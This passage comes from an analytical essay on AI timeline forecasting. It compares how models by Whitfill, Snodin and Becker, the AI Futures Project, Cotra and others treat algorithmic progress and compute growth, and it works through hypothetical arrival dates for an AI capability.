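The simplest link to compute is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from two trends that were both roughly exponential up to 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew at a steady rate. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, so that

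growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate γ at about 0.45 from models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They also assume that research progress depends only on compute for experiments:

growth of algorithms = r × growth of experimental compute

Here r is the returns to research effort, which Ho and Whitfill put at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

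growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The multiplier is about 0.45 × 1.95, or 0.89. Doubling all research compute therefore makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how much this could matter using OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In their projection, a model with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. This delay is longer because models are further from the 80% milestone, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows.

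The assumption about hiring matters less than the assumption about returns to compute. If hiring continues at its old pace while compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon still falls by about 45%, not much less than 50%. But the data show signs that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, and allowing for this increases the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

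The model rules out progress driven mainly by AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips. If that kind of progress is possible, the delays could be much shorter. Past advances give mixed evidence for the link to compute. Josephson and his team support it, but Barnett's list of innovations from small experiments counts against it. The dates are probably too late, because METR has since revised its doubling time downwards.

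### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is the most detailed forecasting model of this kind. It calculates the rate of algorithmic progress during each simulation from the compute available for experiments, the work of human and AI programmers, "research taste" (skill in choosing experiments and learning from them), and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues run many simulations with inputs drawn from probability distributions. In most of them, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AI that matches people at almost everything.

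The first main milestone is the Automated Coder. The 2026 updates define it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In December 2025, Lifland's median was mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Both men chose later dates than the model's results because they thought the model was more likely to have left out obstacles than to have exaggerated them.

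The new model forecasts a similar milestone up to five years later than the group's April 2025 model did. About two of those years arise because AI contributes less to research before coding is fully automated in the new model, partly because the older one didn't properly allow for diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, counting experimental compute as an input adds another, and changes to other inputs add the last. Basing the rate of progress on its causes therefore made the forecast later, even though the group expects AI to speed up research.

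#### Where the finish line comes from

The AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder depends less on the measured rate of algorithmic progress than Cotra's date did. Cotra took her requirement from biology, so any error in the rate moved her date directly. The AI Futures Project originally set its requirement by extending METR's trend in time horizons, which already reflects past algorithmic progress.

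*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best models at 161 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rising by 15 points a year. If an ability appears at 206 points and the trend continues, models will gain it in three years, whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 10-fold a year.

The split between algorithms and compute matters once compute growth changes. Suppose growth in training compute slows from 3.6-fold a year to 1.9-fold, so that each doubling takes twice as long. If algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, total progress slows by 27%. If they keep improving 10-fold a year, it slows by only 18%. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, total progress slows by 50% in both cases. For this kind of forecast, knowing whether algorithmic progress depends on compute growth is more useful than knowing the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

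The shape of the trend can matter even more. Kokotajlo expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last, and on that assumption the December model gave a date of 2029 for the Automated Coder. With a plain exponential trend and the other inputs unchanged, the date was 2034. With the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in more recent AI models, the plain exponential trend gave 2030.

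#### Measuring work instead of tests

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group then added two ways to set the requirement that don't rely on time horizons. One extends the relationship between capability and revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers.

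For the simple version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimates that the current speed-up is 2, that the milestone requires a speed-up of 20, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. The milestone would arrive about 21 months after the August 2026 update, in the spring of 2028.

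This method needs neither a benchmark score nor a figure for algorithmic progress. Its weakness is that it depends on the current speed-up, for which estimates differ widely. A METR study found 1.04- to 1.2-fold, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, while the average answer in an Anthropic survey was 4-fold. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all of them, so they are not fully independent. They also all concern programming, so they tell us little about abilities that are harder to check.

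The table compares how these forecasts treat the rate. The dates are for different milestones, so they aren't direct competitors.

| Forecast | How it treats algorithmic progress | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | One fixed halving time for each biological comparison | Transformative model | 2050, later revised to 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Depends on research spending and AI's help | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | About 2040 |
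| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | A distribution, multiplied by an uncertain transfer factor | Transformative model | – |
| GATE, 2025 | Depends on research inputs and AI's help | AI able to do all tasks | 2034 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Proportional to compute growth | One-month time horizon at 50% | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Depends on compute, labour and research taste, with distributions for the inputs | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

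### One forecast, three ways

A hypothetical forecast can show how much each way of treating the rate matters. Suppose some ability needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the best models in January 2027. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year until January 2029 and 1.9-fold a year after that. Only algorithmic progress differs between versions of the forecast.

If algorithms improve at a **constant rate** of 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year at first and has risen 117-fold by January 2029. Growth then slows to 5.7-fold a year, so the remaining 86-fold rise takes about 2.6 years, and the ability arrives in July 2031.

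**If the rate is tied to compute**, algorithms improve 3-fold a year until growth in compute slows in January 2029, then 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 3.3-fold a year. The remaining 86-fold increase takes 3.7 years, so the ability arrives in September 2032.

**A lower rate for a poorly measured ability.** Here Cotra's adjustment applies from the start, so algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute rises only 39-fold by January 2029, and the ability arrives in August 2033.

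Combining the last two assumptions pushes the date to January 2035. Algorithms would then improve 1.7-fold a year until 2029 and 1.3-fold a year afterwards. In 2020, Cotra also assumed a rate of 1.3-fold a year.

The starting rate matters about as much as these structural choices. If the rate stays constant at 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess, the ability arrives in September 2029. At constant rates of 50-fold and 2-fold a year, the ends of his 80% interval, it arrives in October 2028 and December 2032. A forecast that reports only the date for his best guess would leave out a range of more than four years, even if the requirement and the compute were known exactly.

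A poorly measured ability could also improve at the full rate but need more effective compute. If it needs ten times as much and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, it arrives in November 2032, about 16 months later than in the first version. That delay is the same however far away the ability is, whereas the delay from a lower rate grows with distance, from about two years in this example to more than three if the original requirement is a millionfold increase in effective compute. Which explanation is right therefore matters less for abilities that seem close.

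### Which rate fits which question?

The catch-up rate suits forecasts of when other developers will match today's best model. At Scher's best guess of 20-fold a year, a developer with a thousandth of the compute behind that model could match it in about 2.3 years. The older 3-fold rate would give more than six years, which could badly mislead a government trying to keep a dangerous capability out of wider use.

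A forecaster who uses the faster rate is assuming that the smaller developer can use published methods and learn from other models' outputs. Without that access, catching up would probably take longer. Others could also match today's best model sooner than the average rate implies if that model used far more compute than it needed.

For rivals with large budgets, the lag in time is a more useful measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an analysis in which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters suspect that the true gap is larger, because no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the time one should have, based on the index. This may be because a benchmark score is easier to match than everything a model can do.

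**How far will the frontier move?** If compute will probably keep growing as before, the safest approach is to extend the trend in capability itself, which avoids estimating algorithmic progress separately. If compute growth might change, the forecaster needs a frontier rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, such as those in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, are cautious, and the 6-fold and 10-fold estimates that include post-training are also plausible. The forecast should include a version in which this rate slows along with compute growth. A catch-up rate would probably be too high here.

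Recent rates already include some help from AI. The AI Futures Project used to attribute the current pace to people alone, and then add AI's contribution to future progress. It has dropped this shortcut, which would have made its dates too early. But a rate from before 2026 may already be too low. In its post on easily checked software tasks, Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt had expected frontier progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect it to be considerably faster, partly because AI was becoming more useful for research.

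**When will an ability that is hard to score arrive?** No measured rate fits this question. A forecaster can take the frontier rate and multiply the orders of magnitude gained each year by an uncertain factor, perhaps 0.5 to 1. With a frontier rate of 3-fold to 10-fold, that gives 1.7-fold to 10-fold a year. The compute that the ability requires is also uncertain, and this may be the bigger problem. Davidson noted that language models looked likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and he expected tasks across the whole economy to vary even more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold error in the requirement would move the date by four years.
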